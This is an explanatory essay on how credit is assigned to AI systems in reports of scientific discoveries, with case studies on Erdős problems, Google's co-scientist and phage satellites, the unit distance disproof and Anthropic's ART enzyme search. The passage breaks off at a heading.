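# How credit is assigned to AI in reports of scientific and medical breakthroughs

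## What a claim that AI made a discovery asserts

An attribution claim is a public statement that an AI system produced, or helped to produce, a stated result. Such claims became common in 2025 and 2026, as companies and research groups credited AI systems with results in mathematics, biology and medicine. Someone who says "AI discovered X", where X may be an enzyme, a proof or a drug, makes five claims: that X is correct, that X is new, that the AI took the decisive step, that without the AI X would have come later or not at all, and that X matters in practice. These five claims need different evidence, and quite often some are true and others false, but people tend to believe or dismiss the whole statement.

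Small changes in wording can change what a reader concludes. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credited the company's AI model, Claude, with finding an enzyme system whose function nobody yet knows. A Reuters report a day later, which Deccan Chronicle ran as *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026), used "helped discover" instead, which means a human may have taken the decisive step.

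### The five claims

A result is correct if it passes its field's test. A proof must hold at every line, another laboratory must be able to repeat a measurement, and a treatment must beat the alternative in a trial. In *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) warn that AI now generates so many hypotheses that science could slow down unless checking keeps pace. A plausible hypothesis from a machine is therefore weak evidence until someone has tested it.

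A novel result is one that was previously unknown, which can mean unknown to the user, absent from a database or the published literature, or unknown to specialists. A result can be new to the user even if specialists already know it.

The decisive step is the one that a competent person or program could not have supplied as a matter of routine. It may be a small part of the work. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) is a case study of a physicist supervising an AI agent as it built scientific software. The agent wrote and debugged the code and transcribed formulas, which took most of the time. The physicist spent a small fraction of that time redesigning the architecture, rejecting a patch to the calibration and identifying the correct formula that the agent had missed. The study counts every decisive judgment as human and proposes to weigh contributions by "irreplaceability, not volume". Autonomy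 is the share of the decisive steps that the AI took without human direction, so this agent had almost none. A single project cannot show how often the work divides that way.

The AI's counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened with the AI and what would have happened without it. Nobody observed the case without the AI, including whether the result would have come anyway.

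Practical importance is a separate question, and people argue about it even when nothing else is in doubt. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved a mathematics problem that carries a million-dollar prize. Scientific American, which did not dispute the solution, then asked whether this was the problem that really mattered, according to the news digest *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

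An invented example shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose a chemist asks an AI agent for a compound that kills a resistant bacterium, and the agent names one that works in two laboratories. The result is correct, but it is not new if a thesis from 1983 describes the same effect. Even if the result is new, the AI did not take the decisive step if the chemist had already found the bacterium's weak spot and cut the list to six compounds, which the agent merely ranked. If the agent instead found the weak spot by itself and searched ten thousand compounds, it did take the decisive step. But if a robot was due to test all ten thousand the following month, the AI only brought the discovery forward by four weeks. Without that planned test, the discovery would depend on the AI, but it would still not benefit any patient if the compound broke down in blood within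 a minute.

The claims also have no fixed order of importance. If that thesis had gone unread for forty years and the compound had been stable in blood, the agent's rediscovery would have been more valuable than most new results.

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, combines several of the claims into one standard. Under this standard, an AI should receive substantive credit when it generated the essential new hypothesis, designed the decisive experiment or proof, produced the central interpretation, and contributed something without which the discovery would probably not have happened. Few members of a human research team would meet all four conditions if they were read strictly.

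### Models, agents and formal proofs

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers until it predicts well how passages from a huge body of writing continue. They then train it further on instructions and on problems whose answers they can check.

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It splits a goal into smaller tasks, searches a database, writes and runs code, reads the results and changes its plan. Some agents can also send instructions to laboratory equipment. King separates agents from assistants, which work under close human direction, and from purely predictive systems such as AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold has been enormously useful to biologists, but King does not count useful prediction as scientific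 autonomy because people generally supply such systems with the problem, the training data and the measure of success.

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. The checker is an ordinary program with fixed rules, and it accepts a line only if the line follows from what came before. A proof that passes is correct, whoever or whatever wrote it, though people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they meant. The check does not show whether the theorem is new, where the idea came from or whether anyone needs it.

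### Where AI enters the work

In mathematics, the steps are choosing a problem, searching the literature, finding an idea, proving the result, checking the proof and explaining it. AI can contribute to any of these, and reports that "AI solved" a problem seldom specify which. King imagines a mathematician who delegates the search for a formal proof to AI but still chooses the conjecture and explains why it matters. Sometimes a program instead supplies the idea and people do nearly everything else.

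In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go straight into a bin of fixed capacity. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Two standard rules are "first fit", which puts the item into the first bin with room, and "best fit", which picks the bin where the item would leave the least space. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, the philosophers Duede and Friedman retrace how Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues searched for a better rule in 2024. The researchers wrote a program that lacked only the function that scores each open bin for the next item. A language model wrote candidates for that function. An evaluation routine packed test sequences with each candidate, discarded any that overfilled a bin, and scored the rest by how few bins they used. The high scorers went back to the model as examples to improve on.

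After about a million rounds the system had a rule that nobody had considered. It first gives every bin with room a score. It then takes the bin that best fit would choose and changes that bin's score from S to

S × s − (r − s)⁴,

where s is the size of the item and r the room left in the bin. The item goes into whichever bin now has the highest score. The effect, as Duede and Friedman describe it, is to pack tightly without leaving slivers of space that no later item can use. People supplied the problem, the method of checking and the write-up; the language model supplied the rule. There was no proof stage, since the evidence for the rule was its performance on standard test problems.

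Drug discovery usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body or in a germ whose behaviour a drug might change. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then test it in animals for toxicity and signs of effect. Phase 1 trials examine safety and dose in a small group of people. Phase 2 trials look for early evidence of benefit in patients, and phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or the standard treatment in a much larger group. AI can help at any of these stages, including in the design of the trials. When a headline credits AI with a drug, the claim usually concerns the target or the molecule, which are chosen before the stages that show whether the drug works.

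In medical care, a diagnosis leads to a choice of treatment, then its delivery, then an outcome. A chatbot might suggest a rare disease after a patient describes their symptoms. A laboratory then confirms the disease, a doctor chooses the drug, nurses give it, and the patient gets better. Saying "AI cured a patient" credits the chatbot with the recovery, although it only suggested the diagnosis. The patient might also have recovered for some other reason.

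Correctness can be established much sooner in mathematics than in biomedicine. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that checking a candidate solution in mathematics costs almost nothing and is often instant, whereas each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, most discoveries with AI so far have come where checking is fast, and agents are now solving several Erdős problems a month (open questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős). Arguments over AI in mathematics have therefore moved on to novelty, ideas and importance, while in medicine it is often still unclear whether a result is correct when the headline appears.

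### Instrument or discoverer

People also dispute whether "AI" can be the subject of the verb "discovered" at all. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) predicted in its title that the dispute would be a long one. Anthropic's enzyme announcement angered some biologists, including Lucas Harrington, whose critical post went viral and was endorsed by the chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly. A few days later, in MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026), James O'Donnell complained that AI companies insist their systems themselves make discoveries, instead of presenting them as tools like microscopes. Some scientists consider that claim incompatible with how research works, since new knowledge tends to come from collaboration and a growing stock of tools.

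O'Donnell granted that cutting 200,000 candidates down to a few worth pursuing is legitimate science, and that it is notable that a general-purpose chatbot could do it. But as *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* recounts the argument, asking whether Claude itself made a discovery leaves only two verdicts, "breakthrough or bust", and the useful sifting is overlooked. Anthropic had been closer to the instrument view earlier in the year. In February, Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) described the vision of the company's Jonah Cool, in which agents would take over slow analysis and coordination so that humans could make the discoveries.

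The argument from collaboration correctly holds that nobody makes a scientific discovery alone. "Claude discovered" is therefore misleading, as is "Fleming discovered penicillin." The argument is less convincing about AI, because the fact that others contributed does not show that the AI contributed no more than a microscope does.

Unlike a microscope, some AI systems select what to study. Adam, a robot that King's team built in the 2000s to study yeast genes, held competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised the probabilities. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a newer example in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the paper behind the enzyme announcement. A conventional search of DNA databases sorts sequences by features that someone has chosen in advance,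 and it misses anything unusual outside those features. They report that Claude picked out unusual repeats by examining the sequences directly, though its choice was limited because the researchers had already decided which family of enzymes to search.

Philosophers also disagree about what a discoverer must be able to do. Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini, in *Can AI Make Scientific Discoveries?* (2025), holds that discovery requires a level of competence and self-reflection that AI does not yet have. Duede and Friedman respond with the example of the pulsar. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a second-year doctoral student, noticed "scruff" that recurred at regular intervals on a radio telescope's chart recorder. She could not explain it, and others worked out what it was. She still counts as the discoverer of the pulsar, so deep competence cannot be a requirement.

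Duede and Friedman propose instead that a discoverer succeeds in revealing or bridging a gap in knowledge. Bell Burnell revealed a gap. On this view, the farmers who struck fragments of China's Terracotta Army while digging a well in 1974 did not, because they exposed the statues by accident and archaeologists were the ones who recognized their significance. The bin-packing system bridged a gap, because mathematicians knew that better rules must exist but did not know what they were. A pocket calculator does neither, since it only speeds up answers that people can already reach in principle.

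Duede and Friedman's proposal looks weakest in its treatment of the calculator, because a very patient person could, in principle, write and test a million scoring rules by hand. The bin-packing case depends instead on their separate claim that the researchers could not have reached the result alone, a counterfactual that needs its own evidence. They also address an objection from working scientists that a discoverer needs standing in a scientific community. They concede that most present systems lack it, but regard the barrier as a social convention that may not last.

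Buccella (2026), in *AI cannot automate science*, argues that AI can assist with parts of research but is far from automating science, and may never do so. Most attribution claims could still hold if this is true, because a system can take the decisive step in one proof without being able to run a research programme. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026) raises the question of which functions of a researcher a given system has already taken over, which seems easier to answer case by case.

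### Credit, causation, praise and ownership

Credit for a discovery recognizes an intellectual contribution to it. King bases credit on what a contributor caused, regardless of who wrote the final paper. But funders, power stations and the people who deposited sequences in public databases also help cause a result, and credit belongs only to the causes that supplied ideas or judgments. Over-crediting an AI means giving it more credit than its contribution warrants, and under-crediting means giving it less.

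Moral praise has different grounds from credit for a discovery. People admire a scientist's persistence or honesty, but a program may deserve no admiration even if it produced the lemma on which a proof depends. Duede and Friedman add that attributing a discovery to an AI does not make it a scientist or a candidate for prizes. People who confuse praise with credit can easily give an AI too little credit, because they find it absurd to congratulate software and conclude that the software cannot have done the work.

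Law and publishing rules determine who can own a result and who is accountable for it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) endorses major publishers' position that an AI cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility or bear liability. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) proposes recognizing AI contributions without granting authorship. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes patent law as settled against AI inventors, so an AI-generated invention may go unprotected or its owner may keep it secret. These rules are not evidence of who had the idea, but they give people reasons to slant their accounts. A drug company that needs a patent gains by playing up its chemists' role, while a company that sells the model gains by playing up the model's.

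Responsibility and credit can also fall to different people. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) describes a peer reviewer who remains formally responsible for an AI-shaped judgment that the reviewer cannot explain, and a creative worker who fully understands a piece but loses credit for it once the AI's help becomes visible. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that, at least at first, whoever created an autonomous system will hold both the responsibility and the credit for its results. Holding the builders responsible seems sensible, but giving them the credit is odd, since they may have had no part in the particular idea, and nobody credits a microscope's manufacturer with what a biologist discovers through it.

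## Novelty: whether the result was already known

The four grades of novelty (to the user, to a database, to the published literature and to the specialists) need different evidence. Users can say whether they already knew the result, and anyone can check whether a database lacks it or lists the question as open. Novelty to the literature means that nobody has published the result, in any language or under any name. That is much harder to show, because a poor search can miss a published result. Novelty to the specialists means that the people who work on the question did not know the result from print, conference talk or their own unpublished work, so somebody has to ask them. A result can also have either of the last two grades without the other, since specialists can all forget a published theorem, and a laboratory can know a result for a year before publishing it.

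### Ten problems "listed as open"

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists Erdős's problems and marks each as open or solved. On October 12, 2025, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, posted that the company's GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". He wrote that it had "solved" problem 339 (the quotation marks are his) by realizing that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) describes what followed. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at Harvard and OpenAI, reported finding solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

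Bubeck's post did not claim any new mathematics. Sellke's wording was accurate as a statement about a database, but Weil made a false claim about the whole literature. The verb "find" made this error easy, because it can mean either working out a solution or coming across one in a journal. The Decoder faulted Bubeck for using the same ambiguous phrase, "found solutions", despite knowing what the model had contributed.

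Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and said, "GPT-5 found references, which solved these problems, that I personally was unaware of." On Bloom's site, "open" means that Bloom has not seen a paper that solves the problem, so a solution may already have been published. Weil deleted the post.

Some critics then understated what the model had done. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that it had simply scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But Bubeck's first post had credited the earlier solution, and finding ten proofs that the keeper of the catalogue had missed is useful work, because each reference can save somebody from spending months on a problem that is already settled. A keyword search will miss a proof if the paper describes the problem in different vocabulary. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues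 (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, attribute the model's success to searching by concept instead of by wording, which lets it search across disciplines. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Terence Tao regards this kind of help as AI's most immediate value to mathematics.

The same confusion can arise when the AI does write a proof. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and another AI system, Aristotle, translated them into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that one of these problems, number 397, turned out to match a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Translating a proof into Lean doesn't show that the result is new, because Lean only checks that the proof is correct.

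The Erdős Problems community keeps a register of AI contributions, which *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarizes. In about 60 entries, an AI solved or partly solved a problem without significant human help, and nobody has found comparable earlier work. In about 25 more, the AI did the same, but somebody later found comparable earlier work. So roughly three in ten of the results that people first thought were new resembled published work. For these entries that share can only rise, because people may still find earlier work for the other 60. The proportion was even higher in a study of Google's Gemini on the same catalogue. Of the 13 problems that the study counted as addressed, eight already had published solutions and five had solutions that seemed to be new.

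### Phage tails and the ten-year question

In February 2025 Google published the first tests of its AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on Gemini that propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. One test used a question from José Penadés, Tiago Dias da Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London, who study how bacteria acquire genes for antibiotic resistance.

Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, spread some of those genes. O'Hare, in *'Microbial piracy' uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, likens a phage to a microscopic syringe. Its head holds DNA, and its tail latches onto a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail determines which bacteria the phage can enter, often a single species. Phage satellites are stretches of DNA that live in a bacterium's chromosome and spread by taking parts from phages. Most take both head and tail, but the Imperial team's satellites,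 called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), build their own heads, or capsids, and take only tails.

The puzzle was how cf-PICIs spread to so many species. *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, Patkowski et al., 2025) reports one cf-PICI that occurs in seven species from five genera, which should not happen if each tail fits only one kind of host. The researchers' explanation is that infected bacteria burst and release tailless heads full of cf-PICI DNA. Outside the cell, these heads attach to spare tails from phages that infect other species. To test this, the team mixed tailless heads from *Klebsiella* with extracts of *E. coli* that contained phage tails but no phage heads. The resulting hybrid particles could carry the DNA across species.

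Before publishing, the team put the question to the co-scientist. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages to widen their range of hosts. Penadés was so astonished that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to the team's research, and Google replied that it did not. The story spread worldwide through headlines such as Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*.

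This case doesn't fit neatly into the four grades. The mechanism was new to the published literature, but the specialists already knew it, as did the AI's users, who chose the question because they knew the answer. Levey explains in *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that an answer to a new question might have taken years to validate.

The literature was also closer to the answer than the headline suggests. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the same team, had already stated half of the answer in its title. *PICI thieves* (Schmidt, Faith and Secor, 2023), a commentary in the same issue, repeated the point for other specialists. The researchers gave the co-scientist the team's 2023 paper, a page of background and a second article.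 "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés later told New Scientist, adding that the system had put the bits together.

The remaining step was from taking tails inside one cell to picking up tails from phages of other species. The team had at first believed that the tails must come from a phage in the same cell. Perhaps the co-scientist reached the answer because it did not apply that assumption. That would still be a useful contribution, though a smaller one than solving a ten-year problem from nothing.

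The "two days against ten years" comparison compares the time for one task with the time for several. The team had been thinking about the general topic for over ten years, but part of that time went into discovering cf-PICIs, the subject of the question, which it announced only in 2023. The team also describes forming the hypothesis about foreign tails first and investigating it afterwards. That investigation, none of which the co-scientist did, involved deleting genes one at a time, photographing particles under an electron microscope, testing transfer between species and working out the structure of the heads. A fairer comparison would be between the co-scientist's two days and the time the team took to get from the puzzle to the hypothesis, which could have been an afternoon or several years.

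Penadés and Dias da Costa said the experiments would still have been necessary, but argued that having the hypothesis earlier would have saved years. That is plausible, though it assumes they would have chosen this idea over the others on the list before seeing any data.

Later accounts have obscured the order of events. The main text of *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) correctly describes the system as matching an unpublished finding, but a figure caption states that laboratory experiments "subsequently" verified all of the system's hypotheses. *A Process-Centric Survey of AI for Scientific Discovery Through the EXHYTE Framework* lists the case as an example of "end-to-end discovery". A reader of the caption or the survey would think that the AI had the idea first and the biologists then tested it.

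### What a retrospective test has to rule out

The cf-PICI exercise was a retrospective test, in which researchers asked an AI to find a result that humans had already reached. Such tests are attractive because the AI's answer can be checked against the known result. They are also easy to spoil, because the AI may have been exposed to that result beforehand.

The most obvious way for an answer to reach the model is through data, so everything it trained on or can look up during the test has to predate the answer. The co-scientist could search the web, so the test depended on the team not having published the answer. That protects against copying the finished answer, but not against finding a nearly finished version in the 2023 paper. Levey also mentions "private documents submitted manually" among the inputs, and an outsider would need to read those before ruling out a leak.

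The prompt can also hint at a known answer, though more subtly. The researchers asked why cf-PICIs, unlike other satellites, turn up in so many species. The attached paper explains that cf-PICIs differ from other satellites because they make their own heads and need only tails. Anyone who reads the question and the paper together would already be thinking about tails. This can happen unintentionally, because it is hard to write a neutral question when one knows the answer.

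Follow-up prompts can leak even more. In a test that Bubeck and colleagues document, the physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole, some surprising examples of which he had recently found. The model wrongly replied that there were none beyond trivial scalings. Lupsasca then opened a new session, gave it an easier, flat-space version of the equation first, and repeated the original question, which it now answered correctly. This shows that the model can do the calculation, but someone who did not know the answer would have had less reason to reject the first reply or to choose that warm-up problem.

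Calculating an AI's hit rate, the share of its proposals that work when tested, requires counting the wrong answers as well. The co-scientist proposed lines of inquiry besides tails, such as how cf-PICIs insert themselves into chromosomes and whether they travel by direct contact between bacteria. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, assessed the top five hypotheses and report that some opened new research avenues in their laboratories. One match in five would be a modest score for an unordered list, but this match counts for more because it was ranked first. Even so, this was one question, and learning how often the top-ranked idea is right would take many questions, with the failures published.

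Bubeck handled most of this better in a less famous experiment on gradient descent, a standard method that finds the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. If the steps are small enough, the function's successive values trace a convex curve, meaning that each drop is no bigger than the one before. The first version of a recent paper proved that this holds for step sizes up to 1/L, where L measures how sharply the slope can change, and that it can fail above 1.75/L. The second version proved that it holds all the way up to 1.75/L. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked it to improve the result. After about 17 minutes, it had a correct proof for step sizes up to 1.5/L.

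The paper was too recent to be in the training data, and Bubeck read the reasoning trace to make sure that the model had not searched the web. The model's proof also differed from the one in the paper's second version. Bubeck states that this was the first paper he tried, so the result was not picked from many failed attempts. The result is modest, since most experts would have needed a few days at most and the model got only part of the way, but it is fairly clear what the model did.

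### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a suitably rescaled grid gives more, about n to the power 1 + C/log log n, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

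In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arrangements of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances, so the extra term in the exponent does not shrink to zero as n grows. The announcement came seven months after the company's October embarrassment over the same catalogue, but this time OpenAI had asked outside mathematicians to check the proof first.

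Nine of them, including Bloom, published their own version, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which gives a shortened proof followed by signed reflections from each author. Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, writes that it did not take long to become convinced that the argument was correct. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a later computer check, a 14,831-line version in Lean that assumes two older theorems and verifies the rest.

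Novelty needs separate evidence, because "open" on Bloom's website may mean only that Bloom has not seen a solution. The first evidence is how much attention the problem had received. Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. The best construction had barely changed since 1946, and Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. Bloom had missed ten solutions to more obscure problems, but all these people are very unlikely to have missed a published counterexample to this one.

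The mathematicians also looked for a precedent for each part of the proof. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. They belong to one of many "number fields", systems of numbers that extend the ordinary fractions. In the reflections, Will Sawin shows why it looks hopeless to improve on the grid in the natural way, by picking a different field and using larger and larger numbers from it. Any fixed field of the suitable kind gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters.

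The model instead kept the size of the numbers bounded and moved through an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated fields. In a well-chosen sequence, a fixed prime number splits into more and more factors. The number of ways to combine those factors into elements of length exactly one grows rapidly, and each such element produces many unit distances. The model then projected the points onto the plane.

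Much of this mathematics was already known. Number theorists had known for decades that such sequences exist, and others had used them to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. Alon and colleagues trace the counting argument to Ellenberg and Venkatesh, and a stronger result on splitting primes to Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. They say the new step was to let the field's degree, a measure of its complexity, go to infinity in this problem. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number fields and had thought of raising the degree, but he found it "a very scary dynamic" and made no progress.

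Specialists also behaved as if the result were new. They quickly worked on improving the bound, which people do not usually do when a bound is already in the literature. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites a paper by Sawin with an explicit exponent, a public discussion that began the day after the announcement, and sets of improved certificates from the following weeks. OpenAI's announcement already credited Sawin with showing that δ can be 0.014.

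The model's training data surely contained many of the ingredients of the disproof, but the mathematicians found no earlier text that combined them. Arul Shankar read the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering, and describes it trying a vast array of ideas before settling on the crucial one. That looks more like search than recall, although the notes may not record everything the model computes.

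A later retrospective test is harder to interpret. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, reached the central structure of the same argument over 15 rounds of exploration. The system could not look up the argument online, but the people who set the problem already knew that it was worth attempting and which way the answer went.

### Whether recombination counts

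The cf-PICI hypothesis and the disproof were both built largely from published work, and some people conclude that the AI discovered nothing in either case. Timothy Gowers makes the most careful argument in that direction in the reflections on the disproof. He proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample, and the next would point towards generalizing Erdős's grid. Sawin supplied a further hint, which is to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers suspects that this list is fairly short, and that the list for Guth and Katz's celebrated 2010s advance on a related problem would be quite a bit longer.

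Melanie Matchett Wood adds that if a group with the right expertise had looked for a counterexample, it would have found one in about the time the authors spent studying the model's.

Bloom's reflections contain the best reply, although Bloom too has reservations and notes that the construction brings no powerful new geometric tools. To find the construction, a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what nearly everyone believed, persist with other number fields, and know enough of a distant subject to finish. Nobody had done all of that in 80 years. Wood concedes much the same point, saying that without the AI's proof nobody had a particular reason to assemble the group. Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious. Shankar concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

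The reply seems stronger, mainly because human mathematics would also fail the stricter test. Most good papers combine known tools in ways nobody had thought of, and journals publish them as discoveries. Gowers would have recommended this one "without any hesitation" to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals. Short hints can also be very useful. Gowers had thought a little about the problem and never considered that the conjecture might be false, so "look for a counterexample" would have helped him a lot.

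Gowers's measure is more useful for judging how big a discovery was than whether there was one. For the ten problems of October 2025, an expert needed only a reference. For the cf-PICIs, one sentence saying that the tails could come from a phage in another species might have been enough. For the disproof, an expert would have needed several hints, and most experts would not have believed the first.

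## Autonomy: how much of the work the AI did

A result can be correct and new even if the AI did very little of the work. Autonomy, the share of the decisive steps that the AI took without human direction, therefore needs its own evidence. The most reliable way to get it is to go through a project and ask who took each step:

1. Who chose the question, including where to look and what to try?
2. Who built the tools, such as the software, the database and the instructions?
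3. Who noticed the result?
4. Who judged that it was worth pursuing?
5. Who directed the follow-up?
6. Who did the experiments or, in mathematics, checked the proof?

The answer to each question can be a person, an AI working alone, or an AI working under a person's direction. The answers together form an autonomy profile.

Any single percentage for the AI's share of the work depends on what one counts. The coding agent in *Physics Is All You Need?* did most of the hours of work but made almost none of the judgments. Giving every step equal weight would also mislead, because the same step can be trivial in one project and decisive in another. Nobody earns much credit for choosing to work on the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have wanted to settle since 1859. For the unit distance conjecture, deciding to look for a counterexample was one of the hardest parts, since nearly everyone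 believed the conjecture.

### The search that found ART

The enzyme system that Anthropic announced on September 23, 2026 is a good test because the company published an unusual amount about how the work was done, and other biologists disputed it within days. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Reverse transcriptases copy RNA into DNA, and bacteria often use these enzymes to defend themselves against phages. ART is instead found in "jumbo" phages, which have unusually large genomes. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene next to it, and an array of evenly spaced DNA repeats.

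| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People chose the enzyme family and the database |
| Building the tools | Anthropic supplied the software that ran the agents; Claude wrote code within it |
| Noticing the result | Claude |
| Judging its worth | Claude cut the candidates to about 20; people reviewed those |
| Directing the follow-up | People, with Claude writing and running the code |
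| Doing the experiments | People |

The team gave Claude one research brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters (groups of similar proteins). One agent planned and ran each task while a second reviewed it, and the agents could open new tasks as they went. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figures from Anthropic's technical report. The search ran for 21.5 hours over 949 agent sessions and used 215.6 million tokens (the short pieces of text a language model reads and writes). The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read. The announcement rounds some of these figures to about 950 agents, 21 hours and 3,500 candidates, but it gives 20 reports instead of 19, a difference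 that does not affect the dispute.

ART came from a side path in this search. One agent, reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, called the sequence "spectacular" because it could see a repeat array "by eye". It then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed its report.

The phrase describes something real, even though a language model has no eyes and receives DNA as a string of letters. Yoon and colleagues examined the session transcripts and the inner workings of the model, Claude Mythos 5, and attribute the behaviour to specific internal signals that respond to repeated DNA. If they are right, the model itself recognized the pattern, rather than the agent simply running a prescribed repeat-finding program. This is the strongest entry in the profile. The brief asked for new systems, and the agent worked out for itself that this stretch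 of DNA was a reason to report one.

However, people had done much to make the discovery possible. Yoon and colleagues explain that biologists already knew bacterial reverse transcriptases often come with a partner protein and with RNAs that do not code for protein. The DNA around these enzymes was therefore a promising place to look. Expert knowledge may also have entered through the model's training, since Anthropic describes a single team that does everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments.

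Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, gives most weight to this human contribution. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) relays his comment to CNN that such systems "are really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". He also pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. "Grunt work" fairly describes collecting 200,000 clusters and scoring thousands of gene families. It describes noticing the pattern less well, because Yoon and colleagues regard spotting anomalies as the part of such surveys that has always needed a human expert. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, whom Recul also quotes, thinks it is a real change for an agent to take a broad direction and use its own judgment about what matters in the data.

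The division of work changed once the reports reached people. Reviewers read them, and someone had to choose which of about 20 leads deserved months of attention. In the second phase, according to the technical report, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Human scientists also did all the laboratory work and found that the array produces several short RNA molecules. According to Constantin, these molecules made up as much as 8% of a *Staphylococcus* phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection in published measurements, which suggests that the repeats serve some function for the phage.

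### Three descriptions of one project

Anthropic used its boldest wording in the announcement, where it wrote that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system. A version that Anthropic edited on October 28, after a month of criticism, still has the phrase "with only high-level direction from our scientists". In the announcement, Anthropic also described the scientists' involvement as "limited to the initial prompt and the lab work".

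Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more careful on this point. He called ART a "Claude-led discovery" and wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares the second remark with the announcement and the technical report. Of the three, the technical report describes the two phases most precisely. In its account, the search ran "without human intervention" until the written reports were delivered, and the authors directed what came next.

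The announcement and the technical report are hard to reconcile. If the authors directed a phase of computer analysis, they were involved in more than the prompt and the lab work. Anthropic may have meant only the search, for which its sentence is accurate. But readers who take the sentence to describe the whole project will credit Claude with a phase that people led. Amodei's "mostly, though not entirely" allows for that phase but doesn't identify it.

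The technical report's modesty also varies. Its title credits "autonomous AI agents" with the discovery, but in the abstract Yoon and colleagues conclude more modestly that language models can "autonomously detect anomalies and drive analyses to initiate biological discoveries". "Initiate" is probably the most accurate verb that anyone at Anthropic has used, because it covers what the agents did alone without specifying who did the rest.

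### What ART does
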